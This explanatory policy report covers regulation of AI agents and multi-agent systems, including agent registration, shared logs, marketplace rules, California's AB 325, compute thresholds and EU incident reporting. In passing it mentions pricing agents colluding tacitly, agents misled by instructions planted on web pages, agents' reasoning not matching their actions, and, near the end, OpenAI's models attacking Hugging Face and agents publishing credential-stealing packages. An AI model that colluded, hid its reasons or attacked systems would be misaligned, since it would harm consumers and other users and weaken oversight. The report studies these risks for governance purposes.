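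A Chinese court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app, of producing obscene material. According to Sun and colleagues, the court blamed the developers rather than the underlying model because other parts of the system had drawn out the obscene replies. A test of the model alone might not have revealed the problem.

### A warning program and the ward it runs on

The argument is older in medicine, where regulators are used to reviewing products. In 2020, Sara Gerke and three colleagues argued in the journal *npj Digital Medicine* that agencies such as the US Food and Drug Administration should take a "system view" of medical AI, because a program's effect on patients depends on who uses it and how.

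Suppose two hospitals use the same AI program to warn nurses when a patient may have sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. In tests, the program catches 90 percent of cases. Nurses at the first hospital check every warning. At the second, most of the warnings are false, and the nurses have got used to ignoring half of them. If they ignore true and false warnings equally often, the second hospital acts on only 45 percent of its sepsis cases.

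Gerke and colleagues accepted that the change would be hard for an agency that reviews products. A program sold to 1,000 hospitals is one product but part of 1,000 systems, and a regulator can't visit them all. The regulator could instead study a few hospitals before approving the program and require the rest to report their results. This would catch the second hospital's problem, though late.

In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the American law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue that lawmakers who require a person to supervise a program should state what that person is there to do. Lawmakers often impose this requirement when a program is unreliable, expecting to combine the machine's speed with human judgement, but a bored supervisor may miss the machine's errors. A person who is supposed to catch errors needs time and information, while one who hears complaints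 from refused applicants needs the power to reopen their cases.

A company can partly measure whether its supervision works. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions, and how long they take. If a reviewer approves 998 of 1,000 loans at four seconds each, the high approval rate could simply mean that the agent is very accurate, but four seconds is probably too short to review a loan properly.

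### Singapore's framework

Singapore's government launched this guidance at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, according to the digital ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). IMDA revised it in May after comments from more than 60 companies. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do (Conventus Law, *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*).

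The framework is for organisations that deploy agents. IMDA advises them to limit an agent's access before they deploy it, decide which people are responsible for it, test and monitor it, and tell users what it can do. IMDA prefers limits built into the software over written instructions to the agent. If an agent shouldn't delete files, the company should block its access to the delete function, because an agent can fail to follow an instruction.

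One of IMDA's case studies shows that how much an agent should do without human approval depends on the task, and can't be determined by testing the underlying model. Dayos, an automation company, scores each type of internal IT request by how bad a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it and whether a person could realistically check it. The agent handles 60 percent of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30 percent, it proposes a repair that an engineer has to approve. It doesn't handle the remaining 10 percent, which include security changes.

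### When everyone contributes and nobody is clearly at fault

The political theorist Dennis Thompson wrote in 1980 about the "problem of many hands" in government. So many officials contribute to a decision that it can be impossible to find one who is responsible for it.

AI products have the same problem. Suppose a data company sells records that are slightly out of date for some districts. A software firm designs its lending agent to treat old records as a sign of risk. The lender charges more for risky loans because it has lost money on them before. Each choice is defensible, but together they raise the interest rate for everyone in those districts.

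Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh studied such chains in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (2023). A company usually knows its own suppliers and customers but can see little beyond them, a limit the researchers call the "accountability horizon". In the example, the data company may not know that anyone uses its records for lending, and the lender may never have heard of the data company.

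IMDA advises deployers to set out in their contracts who is responsible for what, and to ask suppliers how their agents handle data. If a supplier won't say, IMDA suggests that the deployer consider giving the agent less to do. This is sensible advice for a large bank, but a small lender that rents a model from one of the biggest technology companies will probably have to accept the standard contract, so it may need a legal right to that information.

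Information alone doesn't compensate the borrowers. A legislature could make one company in the chain strictly liable, or let victims collect full damages from any of the companies, which would then divide the cost among themselves.

### Agents that belong to different owners

A company that runs every agent in a system can test them together. In an example from IMDA, one customer-support agent offers refunds to settle complaints quickly, while another of the company's agents blocks refunds above a certain amount. Each agent does its job, but testing them together would expose the conflict, and the company could then change either one. IMDA therefore recommends testing agents both individually and together.

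Nobody can run that trial for the lender's and the broker's agents unless both companies cooperate. The lender can't inspect the broker's agent, which may also change next week. If 50 lenders each deal with the same 40 brokers, there are 2,000 pairs to test, and every update to one lender's agent means repeating 40 tests. The drug company MSD, another of IMDA's case studies, avoids the problem by keeping each outside vendor's agents within that vendor's own software unless MSD decides otherwise. A lender that finds its customers through brokers can't keep its agent separate from theirs in this way.

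*Distributional AGI Safety*, a 2025 paper by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, adds a more speculative reason to look at groups of agents. In its example, one agent finds company filings, a second extracts the figures, a third runs calculations, and a fourth assigns the work and combines the results. Together they produce a financial analysis that none could have produced alone. The researchers think that an AI able to do any task people routinely do might first appear as a network like this, and that people might not immediately recognise it. If a law only requires tests of individual models, every part of the network could pass without anyone examining what the whole can do.

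The case for regulating dealings between agents doesn't depend on that hypothesis about future networks, because two agents are enough to cause the problem in the lending example.

### Who acted, and for whom

A court that investigates a deal between two agents must first establish which agents took part. *AI Identity* (2026) explains why this is hard. Anyone who has a model's parameters can run many copies at once, and a copy may keep no memory from one conversation to the next. An agent can also create other agents and give them parts of its task.

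The court must then find out whom each agent was working for. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, notes that users of mid-2025 shopping agents had to type in a name and card number for every purchase, so the seller knew who the customer was. An agent that works alone for days might hire a warehouse without the owner ever learning whom the agent works for, so the owner won't know whom to sue if the bill goes unpaid.

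In Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, the proposed remedy is a set of shared technical systems outside the agents, much as road safety depends on traffic lights and number plates as well as on good drivers. One part would tie an agent to a legal person. Together with Hadfield's proposal for registration, it might work like this:

1. A company proves its legal identity to a registrar.
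2. The registrar issues an identifier for the company's agent, with a digital key. The agent uses the key to sign its messages in a way that others can check but can't forge.
3. Before dealing with the agent, the other side checks the signature and whether the identifier is still valid.
4. If something goes wrong, a court can order the registrar to name the company.

Chan and colleagues would give each running copy of an agent its own identifier, because copies of the same agent can work for different people. The identifier could also link a copy to any agents it creates. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes a fuller record that also covers the agent's program, its behaviour, who owns it and who gave it authority.

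An identifier helps a victim find an agent's owner but reveals little about whether the agent is safe. *AI Identity* points out that the same model can respond differently to the same input, so verifying an agent's identity can't guarantee how it will behave. Chan and colleagues suggest attaching certificates to identifiers, for example to confirm that a person regularly reviews the agent's actions. As a caution, they cite TRUSTe, a company that often certified websites' privacy policies without checking them. One researcher found that the sites it certified were significantly less trustworthy than the others.

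### Registration as an off-switch

Companies could adopt identifiers voluntarily, but Hadfield wants the law to require registration, as it does for corporations. A public record shows who accepts legal papers for a corporation, so someone can sue it without tracking down its shareholders. According to Hadfield, the United States has no registration system specifically for AI, while China registers algorithms and chatbots.

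Businesses that deal with agents would do much of the enforcement. Employers already face penalties if they fail to check that a new employee is allowed to work in the country. Similarly, a broker could face a penalty for letting its agent deal with an unregistered one. If an agent broke the law, the government could cancel its registration, and law-abiding businesses would have to stop dealing with it. The agent would quickly lose its commercial value, even if its owner was abroad and ignored the government.

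This would work best against agents that need honest customers. It would work less well against a fraudster's agent that telephones pensioners, because that agent doesn't need to deal with businesses that check registration. Chan and colleagues also observe that agents may soon be able to use websites built for people, in which case an unregistered agent could pass as a human customer. They suggest giving agents separate entrances to online services, with faster access as an incentive. It would be easier to encourage agents to use these entrances before they can use the ordinary websites.

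Cancelling a registration is also drastic. If a lender runs 400 copies of an agent and a malicious web page misleads one of them, shutting down all 400 would leave many applicants without a loan, so a registrar would need the power to suspend a single copy.

### Keeping a record of the exchange

Once the court knows who owns the agents, it needs to know what the agents did. Tomašev and colleagues want a record that no participant can secretly alter. Each entry would contain a short code calculated from the entry before it. If someone later changed an old offer from 8 percent to 9, the code calculated from that entry would no longer match the one stored in the next, and an inspector would notice.

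Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company in IMDA's case studies, does something similar for its payroll agent. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a digital authorisation that lists the employee records the agent may use and the most it may pay out. Secure hardware blocks anything outside those limits and records the attempt, so an investigator could compare an attempted overpayment with what the director had authorised.

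Payroll involves one company, but a deal between a lender and a broker involves two. If each keeps its own log, the logs may disagree, so they would need a shared record or a copy signed by both. Even a perfect record would show what the agents offered and accepted, but not necessarily why. IMDA warns that an agent's written reasoning may not faithfully explain its actions.

### Rules of the marketplace

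A platform where agents deal with each other can have its own rules. Tomašev and colleagues propose several, partly borrowed from financial markets. For example, an operator could automatically pause trading if the number of transactions suddenly jumped, starting with the agents responsible and stopping everyone only if that failed.

It could also require a deposit from agents that do risky work, and keep the money if they cheat. Suppose an agent could gain $500 by misrepresenting a loan and would lose a $10,000 deposit if caught. Cheating stops paying once the chance of getting caught exceeds

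$500 ÷ $10,000 = 5 percent.

A small fee on each message would discourage agents from flooding the market with them. At a tenth of a cent per message, a normal negotiation of 20 messages would cost two cents, but sending a million messages to probe another agent for weaknesses would cost $1,000.

Tomašev and colleagues would use other AI systems to apply the rules, judging whether an agent had been negligent or had completed its task, and they accept that those judges would need protection from manipulation. They also worry that unsafe agents could drive out safe ones, because safety checks cost money and take time. They want certified agents to be able to charge more, which requires customers who value the certificate.

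A market can also be too well protected to be useful. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) classifies agent markets by whether someone designed them or they emerged on their own, and by how freely they connect to the human economy. That connection is the feature people can control. An isolated market is good for experiments, but one that arranges home loans has to connect to the people who borrow.

The lender's and broker's agents may exchange messages directly instead of using a marketplace, with no operator to set rules. A legislature could require certain dealings to go through a licensed marketplace, as American law did for many derivatives trades after the 2008 financial crisis. This would give the government an operator to regulate, but the operator would need supervision too, because it would earn more from a busy market than from a paused one.

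### Supervising the market

A supervisor could look across many companies and marketplaces for patterns that no participant can see. Tomašev and colleagues want continuous tracking of risk indicators, trained human overseers with the authority to intervene, and software that searches for suspicious groups of agents. For example, supposedly independent agents might sell the same thing to each other in a circle or keep their prices suspiciously close.

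The supervisor's main advantage over a court is that a legislature could let it act without finding anyone at fault. If two careful companies had produced a bad result together, the supervisor could order one of them to change its agent. But it would sometimes be wrong. Agents deal too fast for people to review each exchange, so software would have to make some of the decisions to stop them, and a false alarm could make a family lose the house it was about to buy.

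### Why competition law looks for an agreement

Competition law already regulates a whole market, but it has trouble with sellers that never communicate. The main American statute, the Sherman Act, bans agreements that restrain trade, and California's Cartwright Act does much the same. The law generally allows a petrol station owner to match the price of a rival across the street, because it would be very hard to tell sellers to ignore the market when setting prices.

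When people fix prices, they usually leave witnesses or emails. Two pricing agents could keep prices high without leaving either. Each might learn that the other immediately matches any price cut, so cutting prices gains nothing, and both would keep prices high. Economists call this tacit collusion, and researchers have produced it in experiments with pricing algorithms. If each owner had only told its agent to earn as much as possible, a court would find no agreement, even though prices were high.

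The law is clearer when competitors give confidential information to the same adviser. Maureen Ohlhausen, then acting head of the Federal Trade Commission, suggested in 2017 replacing the word "algorithm" with "a guy named Bob". If Bob isn't allowed to collect every competitor's confidential pricing plans and then tell them all what to charge, software probably isn't either. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 325* (2025), an analysis of a state bill, cites this test and a lawsuit by the US Justice Department and several states against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The committee added that federal courts had dismissed cases in which the software used public information and its users hadn't agreed to follow its recommendations.

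### California's AB 325

California responded with AB 325, which took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The enacted text, California Legislature's *AB 325* (2025), covers any "common pricing algorithm", meaning a method that two or more businesses use and that draws on competitors' data to influence a price or another commercial term, such as how much a business supplies. It bans using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy. It also bans anyone who uses or distributes one from coercing another business to adopt the algorithm's recommendation, and this second ban doesn't mention an agreement.

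AB 325 also makes it easier to start a case. In federal court, as Morgan Lewis (2025) explains, a claimant generally has to state facts that rule out the possibility that the companies acted independently. Under AB 325, the claimant only has to state facts that make a conspiracy plausible. This matters because the best evidence is usually on the companies' computers, and a claimant can seldom demand it until a judge has let the case proceed. In *AB 325* (2025), an analysis of an earlier draft, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called algorithmic price-fixing more efficient than the traditional kind and even harder to detect.

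Suppose three lenders in a town all charge 9 percent when competition would bring the rate down to 8. The result under AB 325 depends on how they got there:

| How the lenders set the rate | Likely position under AB 325 |
|---|---|
| They agree to use one pricing program that draws on all three lenders' data | Illegal |
| The program's seller cuts off any lender that charges less than it recommends | Illegal coercion, even without an agreement |
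| Each lender's own agent watches public rates and learns not to undercut the others | Not covered |

The last row matters most for agents with different owners. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that the law does not affect companies with their own pricing tools. Adams James, Ohana and Smith, in *AB 325 and SB 763*, describe the law as "same prohibited conduct, new lower pleading standard". According to Morgan Lewis, legislators first wanted to ban pricing algorithms that rely on competitors' nonpublic data, but they dropped the idea. Even that ban would not have covered agents that learn from public prices.

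AB 325 therefore helps people prove an agreement and does little where there is none. A legislature could make the high price itself illegal, but the lenders would then need to know what price was low enough, and the government would in effect be setting interest rates. A market supervisor could take a more modest step, such as slowing how quickly agents react to each other, so that a lender that cut its rate would win some customers before the others followed.

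### A system that nobody owns

Critics of whole-system regulation object that a law has to apply to specific people or organizations. A government can fine a bank but not the relationship between the bank's agent and a broker's.

Registration deals with part of this, because every agent would have a known owner and every marketplace a known operator. The problem of many hands would remain, because the government might know both owners and still have no good reason to blame either. A no-fault fund could compensate people in such cases. If a marketplace handled two million loans a year, a charge of 50 cents on each would raise $1 million for borrowers whose losses did not result from anyone's carelessness.

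Another suggestion is to apply the law to the agent itself. Hadfield thinks there is a reasonable chance that agents will eventually need to sue and be sued directly, as corporations do, because tracing every deal back to a person would be slow and costly. Such an agent would have to hold assets or insurance. In *Beyond Tools and Persons*, Ning and Ding (2026) propose limited legal personhood only for the most autonomous systems, and they report the common worry that people would use their agents to avoid liability. Idaho and Utah have already declared that AI is not a legal person.

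The worry seems justified for now. An owner could give an agent $20,000, have it make deals worth millions and walk away if they went badly. Unless the law required much larger reserves, victims would be better off with a rule that let them trace the agent to its owner.

### Privacy and cost

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that tying agents to people would reduce anonymity, which protects whistleblowers and people with unpopular ideas. Criminals could also steal identifiers, or use a leaked log to learn which agents handle large payments and which websites those agents visit, then plant harmful instructions on those sites. Chan and colleagues therefore don't want identification in every case. A lender has little claim to anonymity when it makes a loan, but someone who sends an agent to read the news doesn't need a registered identifier.

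Shared records can also be dangerous in a market with few sellers. If every lender could read the whole record, each would immediately see its rivals' offers, which is the information agents need to keep rates high, so only the supervisor should have that access.

Storing records of ten million negotiations a year, at one megabyte each, would take ten terabytes and cost a few thousand dollars a year with a cloud provider. But human reviewers spending five minutes on each negotiation would need more than 800,000 hours, so software would have to do nearly all the checking, with people looking at samples and alarms. The supervisor would also have to protect a collection of confidential loan files that would be a target for many thieves.

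Small companies would feel the other costs most. Each would have to register its agents, sign its messages and check everyone else's identifiers. If a few large technology companies ran the identification system, they could decide who gets to trade.

### The loan under a whole-system law

Suppose the law requires the lender and the broker to register their agents and keep a shared record of the bargaining, and lets a supervisor read it. The supervisor sorts the loans by district and finds that the lender's agent first offers 9 percent to everyone with similar credit. In most districts, the broker's agent makes five counteroffers and gets the rate down to 8 percent. In the districts with worse terms, it accepts 8.8 percent after one counteroffer. On a $200,000 loan, the difference costs the borrower about $1,600 in extra interest in the first year.

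The record also shows the likely cause. The broker's agent settles quickly for applicants who need money soon, and more people in those districts do. The lender's agent lowers its rate only in response to a counteroffer. When the lender tested its agent against a standard bargaining partner, every district got the same terms. The broker's tests showed that its agent got urgent clients their money quickly, as intended.

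AB 325 wouldn't help here, because the lender and the broker aren't competitors, and a loan is an ordinary contract between two sides. The supervisor could instead order the lender to offer its final rate at the start, or the broker to bargain equally hard for everyone, without showing that either had been careless. But it would first have to think of sorting the loans by district, and the record would have to include enough about each applicant's credit to compare them fairly.

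New applicants would then get better terms. People who had already borrowed at 8.8 percent would get nothing back unless the legislature had also decided who pays when nobody is at fault. The lender would be the obvious choice, because it collected the extra interest.

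## Can a law define its target in terms that last?

In the lending case, the lender's model was above the compute thresholds and the broker's was below them. The thresholds were easy to apply, but a law on models would have used them to give the heavier duties to the developer of the lender's model, even though the harm came from the broker's agent settling too quickly.

A legal definition can fail because nobody can tell what it covers. It can also be clear but, over time, no longer match the danger legislators had in mind, which is the usual complaint about definitions based on training compute.

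### What training compute leaves out

When the Biden administration set its threshold at 10^26 operations in 2023, developers improved language models mainly by making them larger and training them on more text. Both took more training compute, so compute was a reasonable guide to what a model could do. Developers now have several ways to make a model more capable with little or no extra pre-training.

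One is to let the model do more work on each question. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem in 10 percent of its attempts, and a program can check the answers. If it makes 20 independent attempts, the chance that at least one is right is

1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 88 percent.

None of that work adds to training compute. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that an ability requiring 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might require only 10^24 in a model that makes repeated attempts and reasons for longer.

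Another method is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training makes its successful approaches more likely. When compute thresholds were new, people assumed that pre-training took about 99 percent of training compute. By mid-2025, industry observers put the later stages at 10 to 20 percent, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan. The computing operations in these stages do count as training, but the newer methods can improve a model with far fewer operations than pre-training would need.

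Developers can also train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, a method called distillation. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported direct development costs of less than $6 million for its V3 model, which had learned partly from a stronger DeepSeek model, R1. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) points out that this figure leaves out the cost of training R1.

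OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model released in September 2024, was an early example. It almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. A few months later, o3-mini matched the full-sized o1 in mathematics and coding.

In September 2026, Ansari compared the EU Act, Biden's revoked order and the UK's emerging frontier AI code, and found that none of them attaches any duty to computing done after training. New York's RAISE Act originally covered distilled models, but according to Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, the March 2026 amendments dropped them in favour of California's wording.

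The threshold still has some use. Ball and Ramakrishnan want to replace it, but they expect the most powerful models of the next few years to exceed it. It is much worse at catching smaller models that are nearly as powerful. Ansari would keep it as a first screen.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) call training compute an "imperfect proxy" but the most suitable measure for now. The Commission also uses a much lower threshold, 10^23 operations, to help decide whether a model is general-purpose. A model that passes it and can generate language, or make images or video from text, will normally qualify. This gives most companies a quick answer, but the Commission allows exceptions in both directions. A model trained with 10^24 operations doesn't qualify if it can only transcribe speech, and an unusually versatile model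 qualifies even below 10^23.

### From no models to 200

No model on the market had passed 10^26 operations when Biden signed the order. The first to do so was Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025. The research group Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to Maldonado. That would be roughly one new model a week between those years.

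Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* argued in 2024 that if regulators keep raising the threshold, they will cover only the largest companies, while smaller ones reach the old level of ability with less compute. If they leave it unchanged, it will eventually cover much of the industry.

The two main complaints about the threshold therefore call for opposite corrections, since the growing number of large models is a reason to raise it and better algorithms are a reason to lower it. If a legislature raised the threshold to 10^27 operations in 2030, many harmless models would be exempt from the paperwork, but so would any dangerous ones between the old threshold and the new. A distilled model that took 5 × 10^24 operations to train and could help someone make a pathogen would be exempt under either threshold.

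Whether 200 models are too many depends on what the legislature wanted to cover. Maldonado thinks they are, because the laws were meant for a small group of exceptional models. One solution is to compare each model with others, as the EU Act does when it defines "high-impact capabilities" by reference to the most advanced models. That definition changes with the technology without anyone amending it. But a model that could help an amateur make a pathogen in 2026 will still be able to do so in 2030, even if the definition no longer covers it by then.

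Someone also needs the power to change an outdated number. The European Commission can change the EU's figure itself, subject to a veto. California's Department of Technology can advise legislators to redefine which companies SB 53 covers, according to the California Assembly, but legislators would have to pass an amendment. The Reason Foundation, in *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, likes the law's clear scope but warns that a fixed threshold can, over time, stop matching the abilities it was meant to capture.

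### What counts as training

A compute threshold also needs rules on what to count. Suppose a developer makes a small reasoning model and does the following work:

| Activity | Operations |
|---|---|
| Final pre-training run | 4 × 10^25 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1 × 10^25 |
| Generating artificial training data | 1 × 10^25 |
| Repeating work lost in a crash | 0.5 × 10^25 |
| Training versions that it later discarded | 1 × 10^25 |
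| Training the larger model that taught this one | 5 × 10^25 |

If only the pre-training and reinforcement learning of the final model count, the total is 5 × 10^25, half the American threshold. If everything counts, the total is 1.25 × 10^26, and the law covers the model.

Casper and colleagues would count everything the developer did to produce the model, because developers could otherwise shift work into whichever category was exempt. They would make an exception for work done only to reduce risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, because a developer close to the threshold would otherwise have a reason to skip it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, would leave out repeated computations and discarded versions.

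They would also exempt models and data that a developer gets free from others, because the records behind such resources are often poor and everyone else can use them too. But if the developer in the example had downloaded the larger model from another company, the total would fall to 7.5 × 10^25, and the law wouldn't cover a model with exactly the same abilities. A developer might also publish its own half-finished model and then treat it as a free resource. To prevent this, Casper and colleagues suggest counting anything the developer released in roughly the previous six months.

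Compute thresholds also raise questions that are harder than how to add up the computation. If models keep learning from their users after release, counting all of that computation could eventually push any popular model over the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan also imagine a covered model that discovers a better way to build AI, which its developer then uses to train a powerful model with little compute. The new model's abilities come from a covered model's discovery, but the same might be true of every later model built that way, and human researchers may have helped with the discovery.

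A legislature could answer these questions, but Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that each state would answer them differently. Two states could then use the same figure of 10^26 and still disagree about whether it covered a particular model.

### If the law names the dangerous ability

A legislature could avoid counting operations by defining covered models by what they can do. For example, a law might cover any model that can help an amateur make a pathogen. This sounds more accurate, but it gives developers a reason not to find out. Suppose a test costs $2 million and has a 30 percent chance of revealing an ability that would bring $50 million in legal duties. A developer that runs the test can expect to pay

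$2 million + 0.3 × $50 million = $17 million.

A developer that doesn't test for the ability faces no burden, at least until someone else discovers it. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this incentive not to test especially harmful because the public relies heavily on developers to find out what their models can do.

Dangerous abilities are also hard to measure. They are likely to appear during training, when they are hardest to assess, and researchers disagree about how to recognise some of them, such as a tendency to deceive. One purpose of regulating frontier AI is to learn which abilities are dangerous, so a law that applied only after people knew this would come too late to serve that purpose.

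Maldonado nevertheless wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to write a definition based on abilities and update it regularly. This could work if something else, such as the compute threshold in the two-stage system that Transformer describes, made developers test their models' abilities. Developers would still have a reason to run weak tests, so the government would have to set standards for the tests or run them itself.

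### Where a model ends and a system begins

People have to agree on what belongs to a model before they can count its training compute or test its abilities. To find out how well existing definitions settle this, Sun and colleagues searched three academic databases for papers since 2012 that used a word such as "definition" within four words of "AI model", "AI system" or a synonym. They kept 37 of the 896 papers they screened and added definitions from official documents.

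Most of the regulatory definitions traced back to a few sources, mainly a well-known AI textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig and reports from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation. In 2019, the OECD used "model" to mean a representation of an AI system's surroundings, which another part of the system used to choose what to do. By 2024, it was also using the word for the part that turns inputs into outputs, and both meanings appeared in the same document.

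This matters little in a glossary but more in EU law, which uses the difference between models and systems to decide who has which duties. The EU based its legal definition of an AI system largely on the OECD's, which the OECD had deliberately written without addressing liability.

Under the definitions that Sun and colleagues propose, a component belongs to the model if it consists of trained parameters, which an engineer can check. Extra parameters added by fine-tuning therefore belong to the model, even if there are few of them. An operator's standing instructions are not trained parameters, so they belong only to the wider system.

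It is less clear whether filters are part of a model. A list of banned words isn't, but Sun and colleagues say a filter that is itself a neural network, trained to spot dangerous requests, might count. Developers often sell a model and its filters as one product and call the whole product a "model", though OpenAI switched from a "model card" for GPT-3 to a "system card" for GPT-4.

The AlienChat prosecution in Shanghai depended on this boundary between model and system. The app's two developers argued that the ability to write sexual content came from the language model, which another company had made. The court looked instead at how they had changed the instructions and set up the safety limits. Sun and colleagues' definitions lead to the same conclusion, because the developers had changed the system but not the model.

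Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, shows the limits of a clear definition. Clearview had collected more than 50 billion facial images and converted each face into a string of numbers that its software could search. The company argued that its algorithm was neutral and separate from this database. An American settlement restricted access to the database but let Clearview keep selling the algorithm. Authorities in the EU, Canada and Australia treated the numbers as biometric data about identifiable people, and Clearview couldn't operate there. Sun and colleagues attribute the different outcomes mainly to privacy law. A judge could use their definitions to decide whether an order restricts the model or the database, but not whether a string of numbers is biometric data.

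They expect their framework to remain useful for at least five to ten years. It fits today's neural networks, whose parameters usually stay fixed after release, but it might need revision if models start to learn continuously. They leave open whether the tools an agent uses are part of its system. Caputo (2025) had already warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that the EU Act's rules for "models" were starting to look outdated, as systems and agents became important sources of risk.

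### The EU's one-third rule

Companies often modify models that others have built, so the EU also has to decide when a modified model counts as a new one. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, so the threshold for modifying it is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations. At Heim's optimistic price for computing, that much training would cost around $16 million.

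Very few companies will reach this threshold. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent of the compute used for pre-training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). The Commission set the threshold high so that most companies can adapt models without taking on a provider's duties. A company that passes it has to document only its changes and the new training data.

The guidelines don't bind the courts, and the European Commission has said it may update them. Its *General FAQ* repeats the one-third rule, which Sun and colleagues still cited as the EU's guideline in March 2026.

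If a company can't find out or estimate how much compute was used to train the original model, the Commission uses a fixed threshold instead. Freshfields gives this as a third of 10^25 operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models. For Llama, the fixed threshold would be about 3.3 × 10^24, a quarter of the threshold that applies when the compute is known. A developer that keeps its training compute secret can therefore make its customers more likely to count as providers.

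The rule doesn't apply to the original developer. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that the Commission considers a model to be the same model however much further training its own developer gives it. The developer's existing duties continue to apply.

The rule's main weakness is that compute is a poor measure of how much a model has changed. Sun and colleagues note that a little fine-tuning can disable a model's safeguards, while much longer training may change its behaviour less. The amount of compute that makes a company a provider also rises with the amount used to train the original model. If a model took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, another company could use almost 10^26 to modify it, nearly ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, without becoming a provider.

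Other researchers have suggested measuring how much a model's behaviour has changed, or listing the kinds of modification that count as substantial. Measuring behaviour would catch someone who removed the safeguards cheaply. But thousands of small firms would have to test their models before and after every change, even though most changes are harmless.

### When a job advert becomes a decision

Laws on uses mostly avoid these technical questions, because people will still borrow money and apply for jobs in 20 years, whatever replaces today's models. The difficulty is deciding which parts of lending or hiring the law should cover.

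Texas's HB 1709 defined a "decision" as anything that could have a material effect on people's access to jobs, loans and various services, or on the terms they got. Suppose a supermarket chain advertises a job on a social network whose algorithm chooses who sees the advert. People who never see it are unlikely to apply. Ball and Ramakrishnan think an employer might therefore have had to write a risk plan and an impact assessment before posting it. The same might have been true if a manager had used a chatbot to help write the advert.

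A judge might have rejected this reading as absurd, but a company couldn't have counted on that. The reading also has some merit, because an algorithm that shows an advert for a well-paid job only to men under 30 shuts out other applicants before the employer has seen any names. The EU's list of high-risk uses expressly includes systems for targeting job adverts, while Colorado's new law excludes advertising. An employer can understand either rule.

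Legislators could have avoided most of the confusion in Texas by naming the steps that matter. For example, a bill could cover software that ranks or rejects applicants and leave out software that corrects spelling. Legislators would then have to amend the list if employers began to use AI in an important new way.

### Whether dollar figures last longer

Definitions based on a company's revenue or spending need fewer technical updates than compute thresholds, partly because companies change more slowly than their models. Legislators also understand money, and accountants already have rules for measuring it.

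Inflation erodes dollar figures gradually. At 3 percent a year, $500 million will buy in ten years roughly what $370 million buys today. If algorithms keep improving at a rate equivalent to doubling training compute every nine months, a given number of operations will do in three years what takes 16 times as many today. At 3 percent inflation, prices would take more than 90 years to rise 16-fold.

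Another advantage, Hyperdimensional points out, is that companies generally want to grow, whereas developers try to use less compute even without a law because it costs money. This supports a threshold based on revenue better than one based on research spending, which is also a cost. But a developer that wants to stay at the frontier can't cut its research budget very far.

The AI industry is growing much faster than prices are rising. A company whose revenue doubles every year would go from $100 million to $800 million in three years, so a fixed revenue threshold could cover many more companies by 2030. Legislators would have to decide whether covering them was a mistake or whether they had become important enough to regulate. Revenue is also a poor measure of danger, because a company can earn a lot from harmless products.

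A legal definition of which companies to regulate may still depend on a definition of AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample clause counts only spending on research meant to produce abilities "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition". A developer of software for self-driving cars might spend $2 billion a year and argue that none of it counts. The clause's dollar figure could last for decades, but its description of the research might be out of date much sooner.

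Laws on conduct may last longest, because they often don't need to define AI. But a lender, for example, may not know what counts as reasonable care under such a law until a court has decided a similar case.

### An incident that the definition fits badly

The EU Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report "serious incidents". The Act defines a serious incident as an "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" (quoted in DLA Piper, 2025) that leads to death or serious damage to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

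EU lawmakers wrote this definition for systems with a specific purpose and didn't adapt it when they added the rules for models. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* applies it to the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Nobody was hurt, and Hugging Face probably isn't critical infrastructure under EU law. The attack harmed a company's computer systems, but "property" in the definition seems to mean physical objects. OpenAI may therefore not have had to report the attack if the definition is read literally.

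OpenAI did report the attack to the EU's AI Office. The Commission's guidelines had tried to close the gap by treating serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model as serious incidents. The code of practice that OpenAI signed has similar wording. LawAI thinks this wording covers attacks by a model as well as attacks on one, but neither document binds a court.

The Act clearly applies to models on the EU market, but the model mainly responsible for the attack was an internal one that OpenAI didn't intend to release. A second model involved had gone on sale that month, which LawAI thinks was probably enough to bring the incident under the Act. The Act might not cover an attack carried out only by unreleased models. OpenAI didn't report a separate incident in May 2026, when its agents flooded a public software library with packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. LawAI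 suggests that uncertainty about the duty to report may be part of the reason.

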